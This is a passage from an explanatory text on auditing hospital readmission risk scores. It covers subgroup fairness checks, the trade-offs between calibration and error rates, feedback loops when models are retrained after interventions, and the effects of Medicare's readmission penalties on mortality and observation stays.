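A threshold that suits a hospital's patients as a whole can leave one group with much less help than another. To detect this, the hospital repeats its checks separately by race, sex, age band, income level or type of insurance.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and the score gives every patient a risk of either 5% or 35%. In both groups, these risks exactly match the actual readmission rates. The only difference is that 500 patients in group A have the higher risk, compared with 200 in group B. The threshold is 25%, so staff flag everyone at 35%.

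| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Readmitted | 200 | 110 |
| Readmitted without a flag | 25 | 40 |
| Calibration within the group | Exact | Exact |
| PPV | 35% | 35% |
| False negative rate | 12.5% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 41% | 15% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.73 | 0.75 |

A score is calibrated within groups if patients with the same score have the same readmission rate in each group. The score in the example meets this condition, and flagged patients are readmitted at the same rate in both groups. But it misses 12.5% of readmissions in group A and 36% in group B.

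AUROC by group is the weakest of these checks because it doesn't measure calibration. If a score halved the predicted odds of readmission for everyone in group B, nobody in that group would be above the threshold, but the group's AUROC would still be 0.75.

### Why the measures conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can rarely meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the event, and the same for people who do not. In the example, patients who return have an average score of 31% in group A and 24% in group B, and patients who stay at home have averages of 17% and 9%.

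A little algebra explains the conflict. Let $p$ be a group's readmission rate, $x$ the average score of its patients who return, and $y$ the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated group the average score equals the readmission rate, so

$$p = px + (1-p)\,y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, the readmission rates must be the same too, unless the score is perfect, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$.

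Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the matching result for yes-or-no flags, a rearrangement of the earlier formula for PPV:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different readmission rates, their false positive rates (FPR), false negative rates (FNR), or both must differ.

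Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same reoffending rate for both races. Both findings were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates.

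### Which check matters for a score that hands out help

The false negative rate is the first measure to compare across subgroups. A high readmission score brings a medication check and a phone call, so the patients harmed are those who score low, go home without this help and are readmitted. In court, a high score can bring a harsher penalty, so the false positive rate measures the harm.

A gap in that rate doesn't prove that the score is faulty. In the example, every predicted risk is right, and group B's rate is higher only because more of its readmissions come from low-risk patients. The hospital could close the gap in several ways, with very different drawbacks.

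- It could flag some of group B's low-risk patients. Matching group A's rate would take about 525 extra places to reach 26 more returning patients. With an $800 programme that prevents a fifth of readmissions, that is $420,000 to prevent about five.
- It could flag fewer patients in group A. That would withdraw help from about 136 people with a 35% risk and give group B nothing.
- It could look for information that separates group B's low-risk patients. Suppose a question about help at home splits the 800 into 100 patients with a 26% risk and 700 with a 2% risk. Flagging those 100 lowers the false negative rate to 12.7%, and the score remains calibrated.

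Checking calibration near the threshold helps the hospital decide how to respond. If group B patients with scores of 15% to 25% actually return 30% of the time, the score underestimates their risk and needs recalibrating for that group. If they return about as often as predicted, the hospital needs better inputs or more places.

### When the records hide one group's need

All these checks assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. A hospital that records only its own readmissions will underestimate the risk of groups who are often readmitted elsewhere, such as rural patients. Neither the calibration check nor the false negative rate will reveal the error, because both are calculated from the same incomplete records.

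Sharing data between hospitals can fix that problem, but the shared data still miss people who need care and don't go to a hospital. A patient who stays at home because of cost, distance or distrust may be as ill as one who is readmitted, yet the data count her as a good outcome. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to LACE, HOSPITAL and two other models in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. Readmission is a measure of health care use, so a model that predicts it may underestimate the needs of people with poor access.

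*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example of this kind of bias, a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra help with complex illness. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs, and its predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. But Black patients have worse access to care, and the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

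Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the case using synthetic records released by Obermeyer's group. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction of 1.35 conditions was close to the observed average of 1.36, but the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'.

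Part of the gap arose because the score was too low for everyone in the sickest third of the records, which included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. But even within that third, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. A model trained to predict the number of conditions directly had an overall gap of only 0.13.

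Readmission is probably a better measure of need than cost is, since doctors seldom admit people who are well. But readmission still depends on access to care, so a hospital should also compare groups on an outcome that depends less on access, such as death after discharge. If rural patients with a 10% score die at home more often than city patients with the same score, the score understates the rural patients' need.

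### LACE and HOSPITAL in Maryland and Florida

The 2022 checklist has 11 questions about how bias can enter a model, from the choice of outcome to the way staff use the score. LACE and HOSPITAL raised the most concerns of the four models. LACE, for instance, adds points for emergency department visits. Black patients and patients with low incomes more often use the emergency department for routine care, so the same points may indicate less illness in them. Both scores also count earlier use of care, which the records capture less completely for people who move between hospitals or lose their insurance. The group based these judgements on published research and found no study that had measured how any of the four models performed by race or income.

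Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) checked readmission models for bias in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, using 10.6 million adult discharges from 2016 to 2019. Their databases link a patient's stays at different hospitals within each state. The table shows results for LACE at its usual threshold of 10. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

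| Patients | Unplanned readmission | Flagged | False negative rate | PPV | Readmitted among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, White | 11.1% | 12.9% | 72% | 24% | 9.2% |
| Maryland, Black | 12.8% | 18.6% | 63% | 25% | 9.9% |
| Florida, White | 13.9% | 14.8% | 71% | 27% | 11.6% |
| Florida, Black | 17.1% | 21.3% | 60% | 32% | 13.1% |

Judged by false negative rates alone, LACE appears to serve White patients worse. Wang's group warns against acting on that interpretation. They suspect that low-risk White patients may return to hospital more readily, and that some Black patients flagged by the score who did not return needed care but never got it.

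The last two columns support their caution without any assumption about behaviour. Black patients returned at least as often as White patients, both among those flagged and among those not flagged. If a Florida hospital gave flagged Black patients' places to unflagged White patients, it would replace a group with a 32% readmission rate with one whose rate is 12%. The HOSPITAL score, which the group had to run without its two blood tests, shows an even wider difference in Florida, with PPVs of about 38% for Black patients and 29% for White patients.

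Refitting Medicare's readmission model to local data narrowed the gap in false negative rates between White and Black patients. In Maryland, the rate was 10 percentage points higher for White patients with the published weights and 5 points higher after refitting. In Florida, the gap fell from 18 points to 13.

The racial gaps also shrank in hospitals with larger shares of Black patients. But in Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, readmission rates were above average for both races, so equal error rates there did not indicate good care.

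The study's Brier scores do not support its conclusion that calibration was better for White patients. In every group and for every model, the Brier score equals, to two decimal places, the share of patients the flag misclassified. The scores therefore measure errors in the yes-or-no flag, and the study does not establish whether the predicted risks were accurate for either race.

### Small gaps and limits chosen by the author

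In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, Adisa (2026) compared 16 groups defined by race, age, sex or insurance, using 62,285 later admissions to the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. Of these admissions, 18% led to a readmission. Within each category, the boosted-tree model's AUROC differed between groups by at most 0.030 and its false negative rate by at most 0.034. Adisa concludes that all 16 groups met the equity thresholds.

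Adisa chose to allow gaps between groups of up to 0.05 in AUROC and 0.10 in the false negative rate, and gives no clinical reason for these thresholds. A model that missed 39% of White patients' readmissions and 49% of Black patients' would pass the false negative threshold. If Black patients in the test were readmitted at the average rate, they had about 2,000 readmissions, and the model would miss about 200 more of them than it would at the White patients' rate.

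The observed gaps are also uncertain. The largest gap by race is between Asian patients and patients of other or unknown race, who had roughly 350 and 740 readmissions. Chance could move a gap between groups of that size by about six points either way, so the true gap could be zero or close to the limit. The study used the Youden threshold, which flagged about 39% of patients, and the gaps might differ at a threshold that flagged only as many patients as a transitional care programme could afford to enrol. The study did not check calibration by group.

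### No detectable gap in 99,343 diabetes stays

Modenesi's group also audited a readmission model for patients with diabetes. Their data covered 99,343 stays at 130 American hospitals between 1999 and 2008, of which 11.4% were followed by readmission within 30 days. They trained a boosted-tree model on 40% of the patients and used another 30% to sort stays into 37 "pockets" that were alike in the features that predict readmission. On the remaining patients, they measured the average prediction error in each pocket for Black and for White patients.

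Across all patients, the two errors differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.8 to 1.5. That is good evidence against a large average gap.

The evidence for particular kinds of patient is much weaker. The researchers tested only subgroups with at least 100 stays and 10 expected readmissions from each race, and 20 of the 37 qualified. Those 20 included 72% of Black patients' stays, and none showed a detectable gap.

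In a subgroup with 100 stays by Black patients, chance alone can move the observed readmission rate by about 6 points either way. Allowing for 20 simultaneous tests widens that margin to about 10 points. The audit could therefore rule out a gap of more than 10 points for only 42% of Black patients' stays, and a gap of more than 5 points for only 9%. A 10-point error would be nearly as large as the average readmission rate of 11.4%.

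### Does the choice of bins change the answer?

Calibration results can depend on how an analyst groups the predictions. Roy and colleagues tested this in their KAISEN audit, using synthetic patients with 16 conditions and outcomes. They calculated the expected calibration error for 1,248 patient groups twice, once with ten bins of equal width and once with ten bins holding equal numbers of patients. The average error was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-sized bins, and the two methods ranked the groups almost identically. The same third of patient characteristics was worst calibrated under both methods, so the main conclusions did not change.

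The largest error in any single bin averaged 0.34, about five times the expected calibration error, and gave a different ranking of the characteristics. Some of the difference is probably noise, because the median group had only 308 patients, or about 30 per bin. For a readmission score, the bin around the threshold deserves more attention than either the average or the worst bin, because an error there changes who gets help.

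### Small and overlapping groups

As with the AUROC, the precision of a false negative rate depends on the number of readmissions in the group. Roy's group uses a formula for the smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. Applied to the false negative rate $f$, with $n$ readmissions in the smaller group, it is

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2f(1-f)}{n}}$$

In a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and a 15% readmission rate, a group that makes up 5% of patients would have 75 readmissions at that rate. If the score misses about half of them, the smallest detectable gap in the share missed is 23 percentage points. The formula assumes that the comparison group is equally small; against a much larger group, the figure would be about 16 points. For the fifth of the group who have no insurance, there would be only 15 readmissions, and the formula gives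 51 points.

In the KAISEN data, error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the 16 conditions. The smallest detectable gap was 33 points, so this result does not show that error rates were equal across age groups. For 12 of the 15 characteristics tested, the observed gap was too small to detect reliably.

The average gap was 70 points for combinations of race and insurance, compared with 51 for insurance alone, but the smallest combination contained only about three patients who had the outcome. Overlapping groups may be the worst served, and they are also the hardest to measure. A hospital can pool data from several years or with neighbouring hospitals. When the numbers are too small for statistics, staff can read the charts of the missed patients.

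Analysts may also overlook the group that the score serves worst. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose an "unfairness tree" to search for it. The method splits patients by the characteristic along which predicted and observed risks diverge most, then repeats the search in each resulting group. When they applied it to six models of death after a heart attack, age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. They warn that results from the smallest branches can be unstable, and recommend repeating the analysis without those branches and checking the subgroups in new data.

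Their method also accounts for the effect of a programme already in use to prevent readmissions. Such a programme can make a correct score seem to overestimate risk in the group it helps most, so the method compares predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme.

### Race as an input

Some models include race. Adisa's includes it along with insurance, age and sex. The argument for this is that patients of one race may return more often than other patients with the same recorded illnesses, perhaps because of housing or follow-up care that the record doesn't capture. A model without race would then underestimate their risk, and they would get less help.

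Leaving race out doesn't remove bias. Kusner and Loftus, in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, point out that most of the remaining data can carry the same bias. Roy's group excluded all 15 social and demographic characteristics from its models and still found large gaps, because it had built its synthetic data so that other inputs correlated with those characteristics.

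The strongest argument against using race as an input is that recorded outcomes can be biased. Suppose two racial groups of equal size both have a true readmission rate of 15%, but poor access to care lowers one group's recorded rate to 10%. A model that includes race can learn that difference and give the group an average risk of 10%. If the groups are otherwise alike, a model without race gives both an average risk of 12.5%, which is closer to the truth for the group with poor access. Wang's 2024 study advises against including race unless it is a biological or clinical risk factor for the outcome, since race is a social classification and does not itself cause the differences. The 2022 checklist is more flexible and recommends basing the decision on the model's use and how complete the data are.

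For a readmission score, it is usually better to measure the likely causes directly, such as distance from the hospital, help at home and missed appointments. The hospital still needs data on race for the audit, even if the model doesn't use it.

Separate thresholds for each group raise the same issue, because staff must know a patient's group to apply them. In 48 test runs on Roy's synthetic data, with patients grouped by insurance, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates every time, while recalibrating the score for each group narrowed it in only 19 runs. These results don't show that separate thresholds would be worth using on a ward, and anti-discrimination rules may restrict them.

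### What a subgroup report should contain

1. **The decision.** State what help a flag brings, the threshold in use and the groups to compare, all fixed before anyone sees the results. Say how the hospital recorded race and how often it is missing.
2. **Counts.** For each group, give the number of discharges, readmissions and flagged patients.
3. **Errors at the threshold.** Give the false negative rate, the PPV and the readmission rate among unflagged patients, with margins of error.
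4. **Calibration.** Compare average predicted and observed risk in each group, then do the same for patients near the threshold.
5. **Ranking.** Give the AUROC within each group, and do not use it alone to call a score fair.
6. **Detectable gaps.** Give the smallest gap the data could reveal for each group. List the groups that were too small to test, including overlapping ones.
7. **Missing outcomes and inputs.** Estimate what share of each group's returns went to other hospitals and how often its blood tests or earlier admissions are missing. Compare the groups on a second outcome, such as death after discharge.
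8. **Limits and actions.** Set the largest acceptable gap in advance and express it as a number of missed patients per year. Name the person who will act if the score exceeds it, and say whether the first step will be recalibration, new inputs or more places in the programme.

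## How a risk score changes care and its own data

Checks on calibration, thresholds and subgroups all compare predictions with what later happened to patients. Once staff act on a score, their actions can affect those outcomes. If a patient with a high score is not readmitted, the readmission record doesn't show whether she was never at high risk or a nurse's phone call caught a problem in time.

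### What staff do with the number

*Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a readmission score in daily use. From November 2017, three Duke University hospitals in North Carolina ran Epic's readmission model every four hours and showed the result in red, yellow or green on staff patient lists. Case managers and clinicians estimated that they could give extra help to a quarter of patients, so the hospitals set the red threshold to flag the quarter with the highest scores.

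Doctors were supposed to discuss every red patient with a case manager. The available help was a referral to intensive case management, a follow-up visit within seven days, a pharmacist's review of the patient's medicines and a phone call within 48 hours. General medicine patients who received any of these had higher scores than those who received none, but Duke's data do not show whether staff followed the score or picked out the same patients by their own judgement.

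Patients just below a threshold bear most of the risk. At Duke, 22% to 25% of red patients returned to one of the three hospitals within 30 days, compared with 10% to 12% of all patients. If the red group was a quarter of discharges, about half of the readmissions came from patients marked yellow or green. A busy doctor could easily take green to mean safe. Roy and colleagues describe the danger as an infection or a medication problem that continues unchecked at home.

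A score can also change the day of discharge. A doctor may keep a high-scoring patient another night, or send a low-scoring one home early to free a bed. *Mandated report* (2018), written for Congress by Medicare's advisory commission, MedPAC, lists infections, medication errors, muscle weakness and pressure sores as dangers of a longer stay. A longer stay also keeps the bed from another patient. The Duke study did not examine length of stay, so its results don't show whether a red score kept patients in hospital longer.

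Intensive care doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether a patient can move to an ordinary ward. Models for this decision rank patients only moderately well, with a median AUROC of 0.68 in the review of critical care models. If 5% of patients return to intensive care, a model with that AUROC could flag about 60% of them and about a third of the others. Of every 100 patients whom doctors kept in intensive care because of a flag, only about nine would have returned if moved to a ward.

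Many doctors may not follow such a model. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* lists barriers to using prognostic scores, including doctors' belief that their own estimates are better. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that few intensive care models have improved outcomes that matter to patients.

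The evidence on nursing homes is indirect. Duke's case managers could see the score when they arranged rehabilitation and home nursing. A high score could lead them to choose a nursing facility for someone who would rather go home and could manage there, while a low score could leave a frail patient without a place. In the Mayo Clinic data, discharge destination was among the strongest predictors of readmission, but patients who go to facilities are usually sicker to begin with, so this does not show whether the facility helped. If a model uses destination as an input, changing the destination because of the score also changes the score.

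Insurers could use the same score to offer high-scoring patients case management, which would help them, or to question whether they need a costly stay in a rehabilitation unit, which could harm them. The closest well-documented case is the cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer's group studied, but it is not evidence of how insurers use readmission scores.

### When a useful score seems to be wrong

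Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of readmission. The hospital enrols everyone above 35% in a programme that lowers their risk to 30%. At the end of the year, 30 of the 100 have been readmitted, so the model seems to have overestimated their risk by ten points.

An analyst now retrains the model on that year's records, and the retrained model gives similar patients a risk of 30%. They fall below the threshold and lose the help that kept some of them well. If the hospital retrains every year on the previous year's data, the pattern repeats with each new group of 100 patients.

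| Year | Score shown | Enrolled? | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 30 |
| 2 | 30% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 30 |
| 4 | 30% | No | 40 |

Ten more patients return in every second year. Recalibration would do the same damage as full retraining.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse this problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, and credit Lenert and colleagues (2019) with describing such scores as victims of their own success. The paper proves that a repeatedly retrained score can settle on one value or swing permanently between two, as in the table, depending on how strongly staff respond to it.

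For example, suppose staff give more help to patients with higher scores, so that a patient with a score of $r_n$ in year $n$ has a risk of

$$r_{n+1} = 0.40 - k\,r_n$$

after that help. The analyst then uses this risk as next year's score. With $k = 0.5$, the scores run 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5%, and close in on 26.7%. With $k = 1$, they alternate between 40% and 0% indefinitely. In the general version of the model, the scores cannot settle if a small rise in the score lowers the risk by at least as much, unless they start at exactly the right value.

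The settled score of 26.7% is the correct risk for a patient who gets the help that goes with that score, but without any help her risk is 40%. A nurse who reads the score as the patient's risk without help will underestimate that risk. Liley and colleagues also show that the settled score does not in general lead to the best use of limited staff time.

The same bias can affect single predictors. Liley's group gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see the drug's effect on the score and stop prescribing it, which lowers their patients' risk. If an analyst trains a new model on the original prescriptions and the later outcomes, the drug will look safer than it is, and doctors who rely on the new score may prescribe it again.

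Retraining can make a better model look worse. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which a hospital improves its modelling method every year, but measured performance falls because staff respond to each new score. Managers who saw only the performance figures might keep the older, weaker model.

### When a harmful score seems to be right

The opposite can happen when a hospital uses a score to withhold care. Balcarcel and colleagues give an example involving ECMO, in which a machine does the work of a patient's lungs. A hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold the machine and the patient dies. When analysts retrain the model on such cases, it predicts 0%. The machines may have improved enough to save similar patients, but the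 hospital no longer uses them for those patients.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) work out when this happens in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after doctors begin to use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. A model does harm under either of two conditions:

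- Doctors stop giving a treatment to patients whom it was helping.
- Doctors start giving a treatment to patients whom it harms.

The AUROC doesn't reveal this kind of harm when it falls on patients who already had the worse forecast, because the harm widens the gap between them and everyone else. If a treatment helps everybody and doctors reserve it for patients with a good forecast, the model is always self-fulfilling. If they instead give it to the patients at highest risk, as most readmission programmes try to do, the AUROC falls.

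A readmission score could become a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if a hospital used it to ration care, for example by accepting only patients likely to stay out of hospital into a rehabilitation unit. The table shows four changes in care for the same 1,000 patients, 100 with a 40% risk and 900 with a 10% risk. Before each change, 130 patients are readmitted and the AUROC is 0.62.

| Care before | Care after the score arrives | Readmissions | AUROC |
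|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the programme | High-risk patients get it; their risk falls to 30% | 120 | 0.59 |
| Nobody has the programme | Low-risk patients get it; their risk falls to 8% | 112 | 0.64 |
| Everybody has the programme | Low-risk patients lose it; their risk rises to 12% | 148 | 0.60 |
| Everybody has the programme | High-risk patients lose it; their risk rises to 50% | 140 | 0.65 |

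The AUROC can rise or fall whether patients benefit or are harmed. To interpret a change in it, a hospital therefore has to know who was getting the care before.

The proofs cover a simple setting in which the new model adds one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real wards are more complicated, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to later work. But their simulations show that a model can be harmful and self-fulfilling even without extreme treatment effects, and that the AUROC can rise by more than 0.1 while patients do worse.

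They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, then staff either did not change anyone's treatment or changed it only for patients whose outcomes the change did not affect. A stable calibration curve is usually a good sign for a model, but here it means that the programme attached to the model is not changing outcomes.

Duke reported a calibration slope close to 1 for its first two full years of using the score, which is weak evidence that the extra help had little effect. If the help had sharply reduced readmissions among red patients, their actual risks would have moved closer to everyone else's and the slope should have dropped. But the slope may have started above 1, as it did for Epic's model in Lucerne, and Duke gives no figure from before the launch.

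### Keeping an estimate of the risk without help

All the remedies are ways to estimate a patient's risk without the programme, which is the number the hospital needs to compare with its threshold. One method, prediction under intervention, models the programme explicitly and gives each patient two risks, one with the programme and one without it. In the opening example, the model would give a risk of 40% without the programme and 30% with it, so the patients would stay above the threshold.

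To judge whether a model is wrong or the help it prompts is working, the hospital must record who received that help, because a flag is only a recommendation. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. When a model seems to overestimate risk, the programme may be working if clinicians follow the advice closely, but the model is probably wrong if they ignore it.

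Comparing enrolled and unenrolled patients is not enough to measure the programme's effect, because nurses tend to enrol the patients who worry them most. Suppose 200 patients have the same score, but half are frail. The programme lowers the risk of readmission from 50% to 40% for frail patients and from 30% to 20% for the others.

| | Frail | Not frail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 80, of whom 32 return | 20, of whom 4 return | 100, of whom 36 return |
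| Not enrolled | 20, of whom 10 return | 80, of whom 24 return | 100, of whom 34 return |

The programme lowers everyone's risk by ten percentage points, but enrolled patients return slightly more often than patients who aren't enrolled, because most of them are frail. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by making each patient also represent similar patients who got the other kind of care. Only one in five frail patients went without the programme, so each of those 20 counts five times. Four in five of the other patients went without it, so each of those 80 counts 1.25 times. The weighted returns are 50 among frail patients and 30 among the others, so the risk without the programme is 80 in 200, or 40%. The same weighting of enrolled patients gives a risk of 30% with it.

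The correction works only if the record shows which patients are frail. If nurses judge frailty at the bedside but don't write it down, the analyst cannot remove the bias. Data from a randomised trial avoid this problem, so Balcarcel and colleagues consider them the ideal basis for such models.

Another remedy is a hold-out group. Liley and colleagues propose that the hospital choose some patients at random and give them ordinary care without calculating a score. These patients' outcomes reflect their risk without the programme, so analysts can safely use the data to update the model, but the patients lose any benefit from the score.

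A hold-out group of 1,330 discharges, about enough for recalibration, would have about 19 readmissions that the programme could have prevented, based on the 14 prevented per 1,000 discharges in the earlier threshold example. If the programme does not work, the group loses nothing by going without it. A group this size would be too small to show whether the programme works, because chance alone could move its readmission rate by about two percentage points either way, and the programme's overall effect would be only 1.4 points.

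A hospital can also keep the old score and its programme and add a new score. In the opening example, the second model would estimate a 30% risk for patients who already have the programme, and staff would use that figure to decide who needs more help. Liley and colleagues call this successive adjuvancy. It avoids withdrawing help that works, but each round adds more care and cost.

Older data can help too, but when a model's predictions drift away from outcomes, an analyst has to work out whether the patients have changed or the staff have responded to the score. Liley's group points out that routine retraining treats every discrepancy as a change in the patients. Telling the two causes apart usually takes more frequent records of each patient's condition, for example before and after the programme.

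Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which some teams of caregivers get the score and others do not. The trial compares patients' outcomes, so its result doesn't depend on whether the predictions still look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### Did Medicare's penalties cost lives?

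Medicare's readmission penalties, which cut payments to hospitals with more 30-day readmissions than expected, also changed care and the data on it. The dispute over them is about financial pressure on hospitals to lower their readmission rates, not about risk scores. Critics worried that doctors would turn away patients who needed to be readmitted, and that hospitals would relabel readmissions as something else.

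*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) gave the most serious warning of harm. Three months earlier, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) had found no sign of harm. MedPAC, which had itself recommended in 2008 cutting payments to hospitals with high readmission rates, also found no convincing evidence of harm.

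| | Wadhera and colleagues | Khera and colleagues | MedPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2015 | 2006–2014 | 2010–2016 |
| Main measure of deaths | Within 30 days of discharge | In hospital, and within 30 days of discharge | Both added together |
| Heart failure | Rose by 0.22 points more than before after the announcement, and by 0.25 more after penalties began | Already rising after discharge; no significant change in trend | Raw rate rose; risk-adjusted rate fell |
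| Pneumonia | Rose by 0.22 and 0.40 points more than before | Already rising after discharge; no significant change in trend | Both rates fell |
| Heart attack | Fell by 0.26 points relative to the earlier trend after the announcement | No significant change in trend after discharge | Both rates fell |

Wadhera's group compared average death rates across four 2.5-year periods, covering 8.3 million hospital stays. An increase of 0.25 percentage points is 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 discharges. Most of the increase was among patients who died without returning to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away. According to The Hospitalist, the group called a causal link the most concerning possibility, but it concluded that more research was needed.

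Khera and colleagues instead looked for a change in the trend of the monthly death rate when Congress passed the law in 2010 and when the penalties began in 2012. For heart failure, the death rate after discharge was rising by 0.004 points a month before the law and by 0.010 afterwards. The difference of 0.006 was not statistically significant (margin of error −0.002 to 0.015). They also found that the rise had begun as early as 2007.

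For heart failure, Khera's data are compatible with no effect and, just barely, with Wadhera's result. A trend that steepens by 0.006 points a month raises the average over the next 30 months by about 0.09 points. At the upper limit of 0.015, the increase is about 0.22 points, which is what Wadhera's group found. For pneumonia, the upper limit is 0.002 points a month, or about 0.03 points over the period, so the two studies disagree. Different methods of adjusting for how ill patients were may explain part of the difference.

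Some deaths also seem to have shifted from the hospital to the weeks after discharge. In Khera's unadjusted figures for pneumonia, deaths in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0% between 2006 and 2014, while deaths after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. For heart failure, the combined rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, so such a shift could explain only about half of the rise in deaths after discharge. Wadhera and colleagues found that deaths within 45 days of admission did not increase significantly after the penalties began.

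MedPAC attributes the remaining rise in heart failure deaths to sicker patients. Heart failure admissions per person fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016, which suggests doctors were treating milder cases outside hospital. The patients who were still admitted used intensive care more and were less likely to go home without further care. But more thorough coding of diagnoses can make patients look sicker than they are, and MedPAC accepts that this may account for part of the fall in risk-adjusted deaths.

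MedPAC also found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended to have slightly larger falls in deaths. This is evidence against the idea that hospitals cut readmissions by neglecting patients, although this comparison would miss harm that occurred equally at all hospitals. A later paper, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, reported that once penalties began, deaths after a heart attack were 1.5 points below the earlier trend among Black patients and about on trend among White patients.

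These figures suggest that the penalties are unlikely to have harmed heart attack patients. Their effect on pneumonia patients is unclear, because deaths after discharge rose while deaths in hospital fell. The penalties may have slightly increased deaths from heart failure. They applied to nearly every hospital at once, so there was no randomised comparison group to settle the question.

### Did readmissions become observation stays?

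The debate over observation stays is about how much of the fall in readmissions was real. MedPAC found that risk-adjusted readmissions fell by 2.8 percentage points for penalised conditions and 2.2 points for others, and concluded that observation stays offset only a small share of the decline. Yet in its own figures, the fall for penalised conditions shrinks to 1.7 points when observation stays count as returns. When emergency department visits count too, the share of patients who came back rose by 0.3 points.

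MedPAC doubts that the readmission penalties caused the increases in observation stays and emergency visits, because both rose just as much for conditions without penalties and for people who had not recently been in hospital.

In *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022) counted observation stays both as index stays and as return visits. Earlier researchers had mostly counted them only when they came after an admission, which leaves out patients whose first visit is an observation stay. Across 8.9 million stays, the measured fall in readmissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia was 0.66 percentage points with the new count, compared with 1.48 under the usual definition. Readmissions for these conditions had fallen by 0.35 points more than for others under the usual definition, but this difference disappeared when observation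 stays were included.

Much of the same team then asked whether the penalties had caused the switch. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) reports that observation stays grew from 2.2% to 4.0% of all stays for the penalised conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for others. After the penalties began, monthly growth was only 0.02 percentage points faster for the penalised conditions. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018) compared heart failure patients who came back just before and just after the 30-day cutoff, and overall found no evidence that hospitals were shifting readmissions to observation.

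Wright's group thinks auditors are a more likely cause. Medicare's contractors were challenging short admissions that they believed hospitals should have billed as observation, and identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013. By comparison, readmission penalties came to $521 million in fiscal 2022. Hospitals would also lose money by routinely reclassifying admissions as observation to avoid penalties, because doing so can cut the payment for a stay by more than 75%.

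Whatever caused it, the change in labels matters to anyone building a risk score. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that readmission measures miss about 23% of patients' returns to a hospital bed within 30 days, because either the first stay or the return was classed as observation. If a hospital trained a model on 2009 records and tested it on 2015 records, some patients who would once have counted as readmitted would no longer count. The model would seem to overestimate risk, just as it would if a programme had kept those patients well. The hospital could count observation stays as returns in both years to see how much of the apparent overestimate came from the change in labels.

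## What happened when hospitals acted on the scores

Even a real fall in readmissions doesn't prove that a score is helping patients. A hospital needs to know whether the score predicts who will be readmitted, whether the programme prevents readmissions, and whether the score identifies the patients the programme helps. It can answer only the first question from old records.

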